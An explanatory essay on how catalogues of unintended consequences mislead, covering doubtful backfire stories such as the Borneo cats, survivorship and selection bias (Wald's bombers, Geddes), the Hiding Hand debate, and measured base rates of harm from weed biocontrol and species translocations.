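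The grades for the main claims in the three cases are as follows.

| Claim | Recorded at the time | Independent sources | Outcome measured | Cause shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi: people cheated the rat bounty | Yes | No, French officials only | No, extent unknown | Probably |
| Hanoi: the bounty increased the rats | No | No | No | No |
| Fort Benning: the bounty increased the pigs | Yes, as a rise in numbers | One research team | Yes, clearly in one area | No |
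| Borneo: the RAF dropped cats at Bario | Yes | Yes, RAF and newspapers | Yes, 23 cats | Not applicable |
| Borneo: spraying killed cats, so rats multiplied | Yes, in a WHO report | Only for the dead cats | No | No |

### How retelling changes a case

Comparing the many versions of the Borneo story shows what storytellers keep. The real flight also carried vegetable seeds, an 800-pound roller for compacting soil and four cartons of stout for a chieftain who was recovering from an illness. The classroom versions leave these out, presumably because they don't matter to the plot. They also drop the word "partly". Quantities tend to grow. Borneo History turned the 7,000 pounds of supplies, a little over three tons, into seven tons. Some later accounts raised the number of cats from 23 to 14,000.

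Other details also vary between accounts. Harvard College's *Parachuting Cats Into Borneo* (2002), a reading for schools, says WHO sprayed DDT in the early 1950s. State of Maine's *Raining Cats*, a handout for a lesson on DDT, says it sprayed dieldrin, a different insecticide, from 1955. Willhite and Dourson's *A true story of chemical risk and benefits* (2021) says the spraying lasted from 1952 to 1955 and the rats brought a danger of bubonic plague. On those dates, the cats arrived five years after the spraying stopped. Sprayed walls stayed poisonous for about six months, so the surviving cats would have had years to breed, and the dates don't explain why Bario still had none.

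The toxicologists Willhite and Dourson end by assuring readers who suspect a fairy tale that the RAF's record confirms the flight. The record does confirm the flight, but it is not evidence for the geckos, the roofs or the plague. When one astonishing detail checks out, people trust the rest of the story more. A long chain of causes should make them trust it less, because each link could be wrong. If a story has seven links and each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the whole story has a 0.8⁷, or about 21%, chance of being true.

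Experiments show some of the same changes under controlled conditions. *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment in which people passed information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent along chains of ten. The messages grew shorter and less accurate, and they came to differ between chains. People's impressions of the danger were preserved better than the facts, because people adjusted what they passed on to fit what they already thought. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases became more extreme along the chain.

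Emotion also affects which stories people tell. For *Emotional Selection in Memes* (2001), Heath, Bell and Sternberg wrote versions of urban legends that differed in how disgusting they were. People were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions. The researchers also found that legends with more disgusting elements appeared on more of the websites that collect urban legends. A story about rats climbing out of toilets, as French residents of Hanoi reported, is therefore more likely to be passed on than one about a subsidy that cost too much.

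Neither experiment tested irony, which most of the famous backfires share. They are probably ironic because people tell them to warn against meddling. A bounty that wasted money and left the rats as they were makes a weaker warning than one that led to more rats. Each teller therefore has a small reason to prefer the version in which the plan did the opposite of what was intended, even if none of them sets out to deceive. This preference would also explain why the cobra story acquired its ending, in which the breeders free their snakes, so long after the first rumours of breeding.

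### An audit of 88 alleged false alarms

Researchers have checked at least one whole list of alleged policy mistakes. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of regulation that critics considered needless because the danger had turned out to be trivial or imaginary. They collected 88 alleged cases and examined each against a common definition.

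They accepted four: the responses to a blight of American corn and to swine flu, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, and the restrictions on irradiated food, but only with regard to consumers' health. They rejected the other 84. In some, the risk was real. In others, the science was still unsettled, or the authorities had never regulated the supposed danger. In another group, a measure against one risk had created a different one. The three researchers concluded that fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precautionary regulation.

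Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, replied the same year in *Regulatory False Positives*. He thought the audit was an excellent idea but objected to how it had sorted the cases. He said Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they had treated deliberately cautious upper estimates of danger as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could class even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why the audit found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner still counted four false alarms in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency.

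Cox's objection weakens the conclusion about precaution. Cases in which nobody has settled whether the danger was real can't be counted as either false or justified alarms, so the audit can support only a range. At least four of the 88 were false alarms, and the true number could be as high as four plus all the unsettled cases. How people judge those cases depends largely on where they place the burden of proof, since critics of regulation will want proof of harm and supporters will want proof of safety.

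Unsettled cases still make such a list less useful, whichever side is right. The critics had presented their examples as known mistakes, so if many were open questions, the list was much weaker than its length suggested, even on Cox's view of the evidence. Catalogues of unintended consequences have the same problem, and their cases should often be graded "unknown". An auditor who called every poorly documented backfire false would make the error Cox described, but in the opposite direction.

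### Whether a false story can still illustrate a true mechanism

People who learn that a favourite case is doubtful often defend it as an illustration. They say that even if nobody bred cobras in Delhi, people do respond to rewards, and the story makes this easy to remember. This defence has some merit. Aesop's fable of the tortoise and the hare makes its point even though the race never took place, and an invented case can likewise show how a mechanism would work. If a cobra costs less to raise than the government pays for it, and the clerks cannot tell a farmed snake from a wild one, then some people can profit by farming. That reasoning is sound whether or not anyone farmed cobras.

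An invented story cannot show whether a cobra actually cost less to raise than the reward, and the story's practical interest depends on that. Nor can it show how often such backfires happen. Let *C* be the hypothesis that backfires of this kind are common and *R* the hypothesis that they are rare. Hearing a story *S* should multiply the odds of *C* over *R* by P(*S* | *C*) / P(*S* | *R*), which is how much more likely the story would be to circulate if backfires were common. A story that spreads because it is funny would circulate about as widely in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely change.

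A false story may also teach the wrong mechanism. The Borneo cats usually appear in lessons about food chains, in which poison builds up from insect to gecko to cat. If the cats instead licked the insecticide off their fur, the lesson is about contact with sprayed surfaces, and a health worker would protect the cats differently. Fort Benning raises the same problem. An administrator who thinks hunters cheated will inspect the tails more carefully. One who thinks the bait fed the sows will stop handing out corn, and one who blames the acorns may decide that the bounty made no difference.

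Teachers can use documented examples of bounty fraud instead of invented ones. Ditchkoff and colleagues cite earlier studies of bounty programmes in which people cheated or farmed animals when the reward was high enough to justify the risk of punishment. They also cite programmes that failed because the reward was too low to attract much effort.

The size of the harm matters most when someone has to make a decision. According to O'Shaughnessy, the story of the parachuted cats influenced the decision to ban DDT spraying. To weigh that decision, officials needed to know how much rice the rats ate and how many malaria cases the spraying prevented, but the story included neither figure.

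## How harmful cases get recorded and harmless ones forgotten

The second premise of the argument from catalogues is that the recorded cases represent interventions in general. This can be false even if every story in a catalogue is true, because harmful cases are more likely to be recorded. An official whose bounty worked has little to report, while a bounty that went wrong gets into a newspaper, later into a book, and finally into a list compiled from books.

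### Selection on the outcome and survivorship bias

Selection on the outcome means collecting cases because the result of interest occurred, which leaves out the cases where it didn't. Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed some filter and stayed visible, and it can happen even if nobody chose those cases.

Selecting cases by their outcome and drawing a wrong conclusion from them can each occur without the other. An officer who inspects every bomber on an airfield doesn't choose them by outcome, but he will draw the wrong conclusion if he forgets the bombers that crashed. An epidemiologist who recruits patients because they have a disease does select on the outcome, but she makes no mistake as long as she also recruits healthy people for comparison and doesn't treat the share of sick people in her study as the share in the population.

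Catalogues of unintended consequences usually involve both selection on the outcome and survivorship bias. The compiler chooses cases because they turned out badly, and a reader commits the survivorship error by concluding from them that most interventions do harm. The term "survivorship" fits awkwardly because people remember the failures here.

*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996), an article on case studies in political science, uses the broader term "selection bias" for systematic error caused by a selection process, whether in a study's design or in the world. "Systematic" means that the error is expected on average. A conclusion drawn from a biased sample can still be right, so showing that a catalogue is biased does not show that interventions are safe.

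### Wald's bombers

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular story, American officers notice that returning bombers have many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they plan to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there did not come back.

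In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compared the anecdote about Wald and aircraft armour with the record. Wald's eight memoranda are very technical and contain nothing about where armour should go, and only one deals with the vulnerability of different parts of a plane. The best support for the anecdote comes from Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald had reasoned the other way. Casselman added this in a postscript and admitted that his indignation at the internet versions had been overblown. But Wallis was writing in about 1980, and his remark does not establish that Wald confronted anyone or that the air force moved its armour.

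The story's absence from the surviving memoranda is weak evidence against it, because only some of the group's papers were kept. Wallis found a box of them when he moved house and took it to Phil DePoy at the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy read everything, decided most of it was not worth preserving, and saved only the items by Wald.

The mathematics is more useful here than the anecdote. The reprinted memoranda, Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, include an invented mission of 400 bombers, of which 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes and that each hit is equally dangerous, however many came before it. Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a hit. If 68 planes came home with one hit, then about 68/*q* planes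 must have received exactly one, and about 29/*q*² must have received exactly two. Adding up all such terms has to give 160, the number of planes that were not among the 240 without a scratch:

68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so a typical hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Wald calculated this without seeing any of the planes that were shot down.

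To find the plane's weak spot, Wald next assumes that the engines receive 26.9% of the hits, because they make up 26.9% of the surface. But only 39 of the 202 holes in the returning planes, or 19.3%, are in the engines. Given an overall 85% chance of surviving a hit, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.193/0.269 × 0.85, or 61%. For the fuselage, which has twice as many holes as the engines, the same calculation gives 95%.

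Among returning planes, the share of bullet holes in any part is proportional to the share of hits that part received multiplied by the chance of getting home after such a hit. Wald could correct for the missing planes because he had two facts from outside the sample: how many planes had set out, and where bullets tend to strike. He also showed that the returning planes are not enough on their own. If every hole is in one part of the plane, perhaps the enemy never hits the other parts, or perhaps every hit on them is fatal. Readers of a catalogue of unintended consequences normally have the same problem, because they see the recorded cases but don't know how many interventions were tried.

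### A catalogue drawn from 1,000 interventions

Suppose governments and companies carry out 1,000 interventions, and writers record each harmful one with probability 0.5 and each harmless one with probability 0.001. Writers occasionally record a harmless one because they want a contrast or misread the case. The table gives the expected results for two base rates of harm.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
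|---|---|---|
| Harmful interventions | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless interventions | 980 | 800 |
| Harmful ones recorded | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless ones recorded | about 1 | about 1 |
| Harmful share of the catalogue | 91% | 99% |

The base rate is ten times higher in the second column, yet a reader would find both catalogues full of disasters. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the chance that a harmful case gets recorded and *n* the chance for a harmless one, the harmful share of the catalogue is

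*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*n*)

which has the same form as Wald's equation for the holes. It is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a catalogued case is harmful equal the odds for interventions in general multiplied by *h*/*n*, which is 500 in this example.

Someone who knew that the factor was 500 could divide by it and recover the base rate. Nobody knows it, and small changes in *n* have a large effect. If writers recorded harmless interventions with a probability of 0.0001, about 99% of the cases in the catalogue would be harmful at a base rate of 2%, which is almost the same as the table's figure for 20%. If a compiler accepts only harmful cases, *n* is zero and the catalogue is 100% harmful at any base rate above zero, so readers can infer almost nothing from its make-up about how often interventions do harm.

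The second catalogue has about nine times as many entries, but a catalogue's length depends on how many interventions took place and how hard people looked, as well as on how often interventions cause harm. If half of all disasters are recorded, ten recorded disasters could come from 1,000 interventions with a base rate of 2% or from 100 with a base rate of 20%. A long list may only mean that many governments have tried many things over many years, or that a popular website invited its readers to send in examples.

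### Harms that nobody notices

So far the recording probability for a harmful case has been a single number, but it is really the detection probability multiplied by the chance that someone then writes up the harm. Even a researcher with a complete list of interventions, who has no need to rely on writers' choices, will find only the harms that people have detected:

observed rate = true rate × detection probability

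An observed rate of 2% could mean that 2% of interventions do harm and people detect every case, or that 20% do harm and people detect one in ten. Both readings assume no false alarms, which would raise the observed rate.

Some harms are also less likely to be detected than others. If a dam overflows, the whole valley knows the same day. If cold water from the dam slowly reduces the number of fish downstream, people will learn of it only if somebody counted the fish beforehand, kept counting for years and ruled out other causes such as overfishing. Harm spread thinly over many people is also hard to detect, because none of them has lost enough to investigate.

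Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 interventions cause sudden harm, which people detect 90% of the time, and another 60 cause slow or diffuse harm, which they detect 10% of the time. The true rate of harm is 8%, but the records will contain 18 sudden cases and 6 slow ones, for an observed rate of 2.4%. The records will also mislead readers about what to look out for, because sudden harms make up three-quarters of the recorded cases but only a quarter of the real ones.

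Selecting cases because they caused harm makes harm look more common than it is, while failing to detect harm makes it look rarer. These errors have different sources, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. A low count of serious side effects is reassuring only if someone was in a position to see them, which people who distrust catalogues sometimes overlook when they assume such effects must be rare. Databases of AI incidents are subject to both errors.

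### Geddes on growth and revolution

Readers of a catalogue may also look for causes and blame a feature that all the failures share. The political scientist Barbara Geddes tested an argument of this kind about economic growth in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all five governments tightly controlled trade unions and strikes. Several concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow.

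Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and frequent legal strikes) to 4 (illegal or wholly controlled unions, no strikes, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. She left out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. Among the rest, repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth, and growth tended to be slightly lower where repression was greater. Governments of slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often as those of fast-growing ones, so the pattern that had suggested that repression helps growth did not appear in this sample. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a test with more variables might still reveal an effect.

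She also found that people can select on the outcome without meaning to. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to explain 56% of the variation in growth. A specialist in the region might choose those countries because they are familiar, but that also selects for fast growth, since they grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Similarly, someone who draws examples from books about government blunders has selected on the outcome, even if they pick pages at random.

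Comparing cases within a catalogue leads to a different error. Collier and Mahoney illustrate it with invented data in which one variable strongly affects another, with a slope of 0.77. When they keep only the cases with high outcomes, the slope falls to 0.18. A case with a low value of the cause can reach a high outcome only if other factors push it up, so the selected cases are largely ones in which those factors were unusually strong.

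If forceful interventions do more damage than gentle ones, a list of disasters will hide much of the difference, because the gentle interventions on it will be the few that went very badly through bad luck. A reader may conclude that force hardly matters, and so think strong optimization is safer than it is. Selecting cases by their outcome can therefore make a harmless common feature look like a cause, or make a real cause look weak.

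### What harmless controls add

The design epidemiologists often use to study rare diseases would also work for interventions. They start with patients who have the disease, because following random healthy people until enough fell ill would take too long. They then recruit controls, people from the same population without the disease, and ask both groups about past exposures.

Suppose a researcher takes 50 harmful interventions from a well-checked catalogue and draws 50 harmless ones at random from the budgets and statute books of the same governments. She then finds out which of them had a small trial before the full launch. The numbers are invented:

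| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No trial first | 40 | 20 |
| Trial first | 10 | 30 |

The catalogue alone supplies the left-hand column, in which 80% of the disasters had no trial. That sounds damning, but if 80% of the harmless interventions had skipped the trial too, it would mean nothing. The controls make the comparison possible. The odds of having skipped the trial are 40 to 10 among the harmful interventions and 20 to 30 among the harmless ones. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

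(40 × 30) / (10 × 20) = 6

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. Here the odds of harm are six times as high without a trial, though careless governments may both skip trials and make other mistakes.

The odds ratio is useful because it isn't distorted when harmful cases are recorded more often than harmless ones, as the catalogue's percentages are. If writers record harmful cases 500 times as often, every number in the harmful column grows by the same factor, and the factor cancels. This holds only if the chance of recording a case does not depend on whether there was a trial. If journalists are twice as likely to write about a disaster when officials skipped the trial, because the omission is more scandalous, the odds ratio will be twice as large as it should be. The controls must also be truly harmless, because undetected harms among them will usually bring the ratio closer to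 1.

Controls do not show how often interventions do harm, because the researcher decided how many controls to include. If 2% of interventions do harm, the table above implies a risk of 3.9% without a trial and 0.7% with one. If 20% do harm, the risks are 33% and 7.7%. The table fits both rates equally well, and a government deciding whether to go ahead without a trial would want to know which is correct.

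Someone who looks for contrary cases can still be misled by leaving out some of the relevant ones. Geddes re-examined Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats set off a sequence leading to revolution in countries with a strong landed class and self-governing villages. Skocpol had based the theory mainly on France, Russia and China. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with this social structure and found eight defeats in war that brought invasion or loss of territory. Only one, Bolivia's defeat in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat.

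Geddes counted one defeat followed by revolution, seven defeats without revolution, and two revolutions without defeat, and thought that this cast doubt on Skocpol's theory. These cases do show that defeat is not enough to produce a revolution. But for periods with neither defeat nor revolution, she wrote only "all others". Her nine countries had each been independent for about 160 years, which makes about 72 periods of twenty years, so roughly 62 had neither. The odds ratio is then (1 × 62) / (7 × 2), or about 4.4, so defeat seems to make revolution more likely. This is very weak evidence for Skocpol because it rests on a single revolution after defeat, but the seven defeats without revolution are not strong evidence against her either. People who collect harmless interventions to rebut a catalogue can make the same mistake, because a list of successes also omits the total number of interventions.

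### What a catalogue can establish

One well-documented case can show that a harm is possible. It can also show that a precaution is insufficient, if the designers took that precaution and caused the harm anyway. Engineers who have heard of such a case have a reason to check for the same problem, regardless of how common it is.

A catalogue also gives a minimum count. If auditors confirm 30 separate cases of harm, at least 30 occurred. If there turn out to have been 1,000 interventions of that kind, the base rate is at least 3%. This minimum can be useful when the total number of interventions is small, but we can't tell from it how much higher the rate might be.

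A catalogue is also a source of possible mechanisms. Geddes calls studies of this sort ideal for finding out in detail how something comes about, and says they turn up plausible causes, as well as facts that existing theories can't explain. But she warns that they can't be used to test the theories drawn from them.

Researchers who work with small numbers of cases have replied that this undervalues their work. They use process tracing, which means looking within a single case for evidence of how one event led to another. Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006), in *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. A data-set observation is a row in a table, with one case's score on every variable. A causal-process observation is a piece of information about context or mechanism that does not fit in such a table, such as a memo in which an official gives the reason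 for a decision. They argue that both contribute to causal knowledge, in the natural sciences as well as in politics.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests for such evidence, and the bounty stories supply examples for three of them. A straw in the wind, such as Beatson's remark that he had heard of people breeding snakes, makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to remain under consideration. Large-scale breeding, for example, does not easily explain the peak in dead snakes in Madras in March 1873, because that year's cobras had probably not hatched. A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, although its absence does not refute it. The live rats without tails outside Hanoi come close to being one. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others, but a single piece of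 evidence rarely does this in social science.

The political scientist Phillips Shively objected that selection harms process tracing too, because extreme outcomes are more likely to have unusual causes. Brady and colleagues answered that this is a reason not to generalize from the case, but it doesn't make the finding about the case itself wrong. Their answer seems right. A researcher can use process tracing to learn that people cut off rats' tails and let the rats go under one bounty, but not how often bounties lead people to do this.

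In 1996 David Collier and Mahoney wrote that studying the inside of a case cannot overcome selection bias, but in 2011 Collier listed selection bias among the problems that process tracing can address. The statements are compatible if the first is about how strong a cause is across all cases and the second is about whether it operated in one of them. Collier and Mahoney also warned that close study of extreme cases uncovers elaborate explanations, which researchers may then extend to ordinary cases where simpler ones would do. The story of poisoned geckos, dead cats and plagues of rats would therefore be a poor guide to the average spraying campaign even if every part of it were true.

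### The Hiding Hand

Selection on the outcome can also favour success stories. One of the best-known examples comes from Albert Hirschman, the economist who doubted that reforms backfire as often as their opponents say. *Development Projects Observed* (1967) describes what he called the Hiding Hand. In his account, planners underestimate a project's difficulties and would never begin if they didn't. Once they are committed and the trouble starts, they find solutions they had not known they were capable of, so their ignorance has the unintended consequence of a project that turns out as well as they had hoped or better. Hirschman had studied eleven projects, and he wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks in this way.

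Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, costs would usually exceed the forecast, but benefits would exceed theirs by more. They measured costs by construction spending and benefits by use in the first year, such as passengers carried or power generated. On average, costs came to 1.39 times the estimate and benefits to 0.90 times, and most projects had both a cost overrun and a benefit shortfall.

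Only 327 of the projects had figures for both costs and benefits. In 22% of these, benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs did, which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein attributed to Hirschman's benevolent Hiding Hand. They attributed the other 78% to a malevolent one. Benevolent cases were a minority in all eight types of project, though their share reached 38% among the 16 bridges.

Their data contain enough true stories for a convincing book on either side, though failures outnumber successes. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than planned but was used 90% more than forecast. A light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany went 78% over budget, but its use exceeded the forecast by 158%. They count about 72 of the 327 projects as fitting Hirschman's idea, more than six times as many as he described.

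The 78% figure is less reliable than the averages. The rule behind it counts a project as malevolent even if it met both forecasts exactly and nothing was hidden from anyone. A project that did better than planned can also count as malevolent. Suppose planners expect benefits of 200 for a cost of 100. If costs rise by 40% and benefits by 30%, the net gain grows from 100 to 120, but the rule counts the project as malevolent because 30 is less than 40. Hirschman's idea is about whether a project turns out worthwhile, and comparing percentages can get that wrong. His claim about what typically happens still fails, because average benefits did not rise at all.

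The projects were not a random sample either. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say that owners of badly performing projects often withhold their data, so the true picture is probably worse. This sample therefore underrepresents failures, which catalogues overrepresent. The result also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases whose frequencies people use to judge a new one. For American regulations, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think the two Hiding Hands are about equally common, partly because companies often find cheaper ways to comply than expected. The 78% also doesn't measure how often projects caused serious side effects, since a railway can cost twice the estimate and do no harm beyond the extra expense to taxpayers.

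In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) answered three of Hirschman's defenders, Philipp Lepenies, Graham Room and Lavagnon Ika, who had replied to a later version of the test. By Flyvbjerg's account, Lepenies denied that Hirschman had offered a testable theory, since Hirschman disliked general principles. Flyvbjerg replied that Hirschman disliked general recipes for policy but was happy to explain things, and that "typically" is a claim about frequency. Flyvbjerg has the better case on this point. If the Hiding Hand only operates sometimes, eleven projects are more than enough to support it, and Flyvbjerg's data support it too, but planners then have no reason to expect it to rescue their projects.

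Lepenies also cited a paper mill in Pakistan, one of Hirschman's favourite successes. Ika, on the same side of the debate, called the mill "a disastrous development failure". Flyvbjerg adds that several of Hirschman's other successes failed soon after he finished his study. The point at which an observer stops watching can matter as much as the choice of cases. Geddes found the same problem in Hirschman's essay on Chile, where inflation had fallen from 84% in 1955 to 10% in 1961. Hirschman suggested that the country's competing groups were learning that they gained nothing from inflation. Geddes extended the figures to 1972 and found no sign of such learning, and hyperinflation began the following year. Stories about backfiring policies can have the opposite fault if they end when the damage is greatest, before anyone has had time to repair it.

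Room and Ika argued that measuring a project by its direct costs and first-year use misses its wider effects on development. The objection is reasonable in principle, because unplanned benefits can be as hard to detect as slow harms. Flyvbjerg answered with a review of transport projects by Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20%. Adding 20% would raise average benefits from 0.90 to 1.08 times the forecast, still well below the 1.39 for costs. His answer is persuasive for roads and railways but less so for a school or an irrigation scheme, whose main effects may take a generation to appear.

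Ika also collected new data by asking World Bank supervisors to recall a project they knew and rate its performance on a seven-point scale. Of 161 projects, only 3% showed the malevolent pattern of double disappointment, and about 12% showed Hirschman's benevolent pattern of rescue. Flyvbjerg objected that people remember their own projects kindly, and that Ika had counted ratings from 4 to 7 as success and only 1 to 3 as failure, so random answers would have produced more successes than failures. The supervisors also chose which project to recall, which is another source of selection bias. Even if Ika's figures are accepted, most projects showed neither pattern.

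## How often introduced species caused unplanned damage

To calculate a base rate, a researcher needs a list of interventions compiled without regard to their outcomes. Biologists have such lists for biological control, the release of a living species, called an agent, to suppress a pest. Someone has to collect the agent abroad, ship it, breed it and release it, usually with official permission, so even a release that achieved nothing tends to leave a record. *Biological Control of Weeds* (Winston, Day and colleagues, 2020) lists agents from around the world and records whether they survived. An earlier edition contained 1,555 releases of 468 agents in 90 countries up to 2012, according to EPPO, the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization.

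Some of the best-known cases of unintended consequences come from the same field. Australia's plan to release cane toads had broad approval in the 1930s, but the toads never ate many of the beetles they were meant to control, according to Unintended Consequences, the blog that looked for documents on the Delhi cobras. Hawaii imported the rosy wolfsnail in the 1950s, and it drove some native snails to extinction, according to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025).

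Undark also reports a success. In 1888 an American entomologist shipped vedalia beetles from Australia to California, where a scale insect was ruining the citrus groves and growers had tried fumigating trees with hydrogen cyanide. The beetles ended the plague within a year of their release. A list of releases includes successes like this one as well as the disasters.

### Four harmful agents among 512

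Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, took an earlier list of 365 species released against weeds and added 147 from the literature and from experts, for a total of 512. They then searched for reports of damage to any plant other than the target. They graded the damage on a five-step scale, adapted from one that New Zealand's regulator uses for new organisms:

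- Minimal: the agent occasionally feeds on the plant but rarely develops on it.
- Minor: the agent feeds seasonally on fewer than half of the plants, and they recover.
- Moderate: the agent sustains itself on the plant and reduces reproduction across the population.
- Major: plants die, and the effect on the population is easy to detect.
- Massive: plants die before reproducing, and the population collapses or the species disappears.

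Suckling and Sforza found no record of damage for 469 of the agents. Another 33 had minimal effects and six had minor ones. Only four, or 0.8%, had reduced plant populations, as the top three grades require. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with this count, is 0.2% to 2.0%. The four were a moth that eats cacti and three beetles that eat thistles. All of them harmed close relatives of the weeds they were meant to control.

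The 512 include agents that died out after release and so had little chance to do harm. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that 61% of weed agents establish themselves. If that percentage applies here, the rate among the survivors is four in about 312, or 1.3%.

Suckling and Sforza also stress that people deliberately released only two of the four species in the places where they did harm, which would halve the rate. Excluding the other two seems too generous. One is the beetle *Larinus planus*, which reached the United States by accident, but people then spread it on purpose, and Canada released it deliberately in 1990. The other is the moth, but Suckling and Sforza report that it did major damage to two cacti after its deliberate release on the Caribbean islands of Nevis and St Kitts.

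The 0.8% covers only direct damage to plants. Suckling and Sforza looked separately for indirect effects and found four candidates, two of which they considered hypothetical. In one of the better-supported cases, native flies declined because an introduced beetle ate the thistle seeds they depended on. In the other, a beetle suppressed St John's wort, which allowed different weeds to grow.

### The cactus moth and the thistle weevil

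The cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, became famous for suppressing prickly pears that had become weeds in Australia. In 1957 several Caribbean islands released it against native prickly pears that people there regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either by itself or on cacti that nurseries imported from the Dominican Republic. There it attacks *Opuntia spinosissima*, one of the rarest plants in North America, and this was the only case that Suckling and Sforza graded massive. They expected it to attack many of about 87 other native cacti as it spread, though it was too early to judge the damage to most of them. Researchers found no extinctions on Nevis and St Kitts 50 years after the release.

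Existing knowledge was enough to foresee this, since the moth was released because it eats prickly pears. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, say that officials should have anticipated its spread to the United States. The Caribbean governments had acted legally and within their own territory, but the moth could cross the sea.

In 1969, Americans released the thistle weevil (*Rhinocyllus conicus*), a seed-eating beetle, to control European thistles on rangeland. It also eats the seeds of native thistles, including Pitcher's thistle, which the US government lists as threatened. Population models predict that the weevil slows the population growth of Pitcher's thistle and another native thistle, *Cirsium canescens*.

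Surveys in Europe had found the weevil on several genera of thistles. Before the release, researchers tested it on only one native American thistle of the genus *Cirsium*, and only to see whether adults would feed on it. The rules did not require more testing, because officials at the time cared about crops and pasture. *The Biological Control of Weeds Book*, from the New Zealand research institute Landcare Research, says that people anticipated the possible effect on native thistles in the 1960s. In Merton's terms, the harm was unintended but anticipated. It happened largely because officials did not consider native thistles worth protecting.

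Biologists judged which attacks were "predictable" only afterwards, which can make pre-release assessment look more reliable than it was. Canadian researchers tested *Larinus planus* on five native thistles and concluded that it was unlikely to attack them. After its release in 1990, the beetle attacked several native species, including Pitcher's thistle. Hinz and colleagues still class these attacks as predictable because European surveys had shown that the beetle had a broad diet, though they concede that the assessors underestimated the extent of the attacks. But an assessor in 1990 had to weigh those surveys against the test results, and wrongly relied on the tests.

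### What tests before release missed

Hinz and colleagues counted every known attack on a native or useful plant, however slight. Of 457 agents released up to 2008, 60 (13.1%) had attacked one. Some agents attacked plants in several countries or in several ways, so the 60 agents produced 132 separate cases. They fall into three main types:

- In 19 cases a swarm of agents had eaten its target and briefly fed on whatever grew nearby.
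- In 58 cases the agent fed on relatives of the weed but could not persist without the weed itself.
- In 43 cases the agent could live on the other plant indefinitely. This is the type most likely to reduce a population.

The remaining 12 cases were too poorly documented to classify.

Information available before the release pointed to the attack in 70 of the 132 cases. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that was attacked. The researchers could have included most of these plants by testing more relatives of the weed.

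Only four attacks were on plants that tests had cleared. In one, a leaf beetle fed on sunflowers because pollen from its usual host had landed on them. In another, a moth attacked the plants partly because people had released a different population from the one they had tested. None of the four did significant lasting harm.

The share of agents that attack other plants has fallen, from 18.2% of those released up to 1960 to 9.9% of those released from 1991 to 2008. The share that can live on another plant indefinitely fell from 12% to 1%. Better testing probably explains much of this, but recent agents have also had less time to spread and attract attention, which is why Hinz and colleagues stopped at 2008. Undark quotes a later figure from Hinz of about 5% for agents released between 2009 and 2016. That figure needs more caution because she published it in 2020, only four years after the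 last releases.

### One harmful translocation among 1,014

A conservation translocation moves plants or animals to help a threatened species or an ecosystem. In *U.S. Conservation Translocations* (2021), Ben Novak, Ryan Phelan and Michele Weber reviewed 125 years of them. They found 1,014 species and subspecies (1,013 in the abstract) that people had translocated within the United States, and only one case that had reduced biodiversity. The paper appeared in *Intended Consequences*, Revive & Restore's special issue of a conservation journal.

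The harmful case involved the watercress darter, an endangered fish. The Wildlife Society, an American association of wildlife professionals, reports that managers moved it to springs outside its known range, where it displaced another fish, the Tapawingo darter. Biologists had thought the Tapawingo darter was widespread and learned only later that it lived in a small area.

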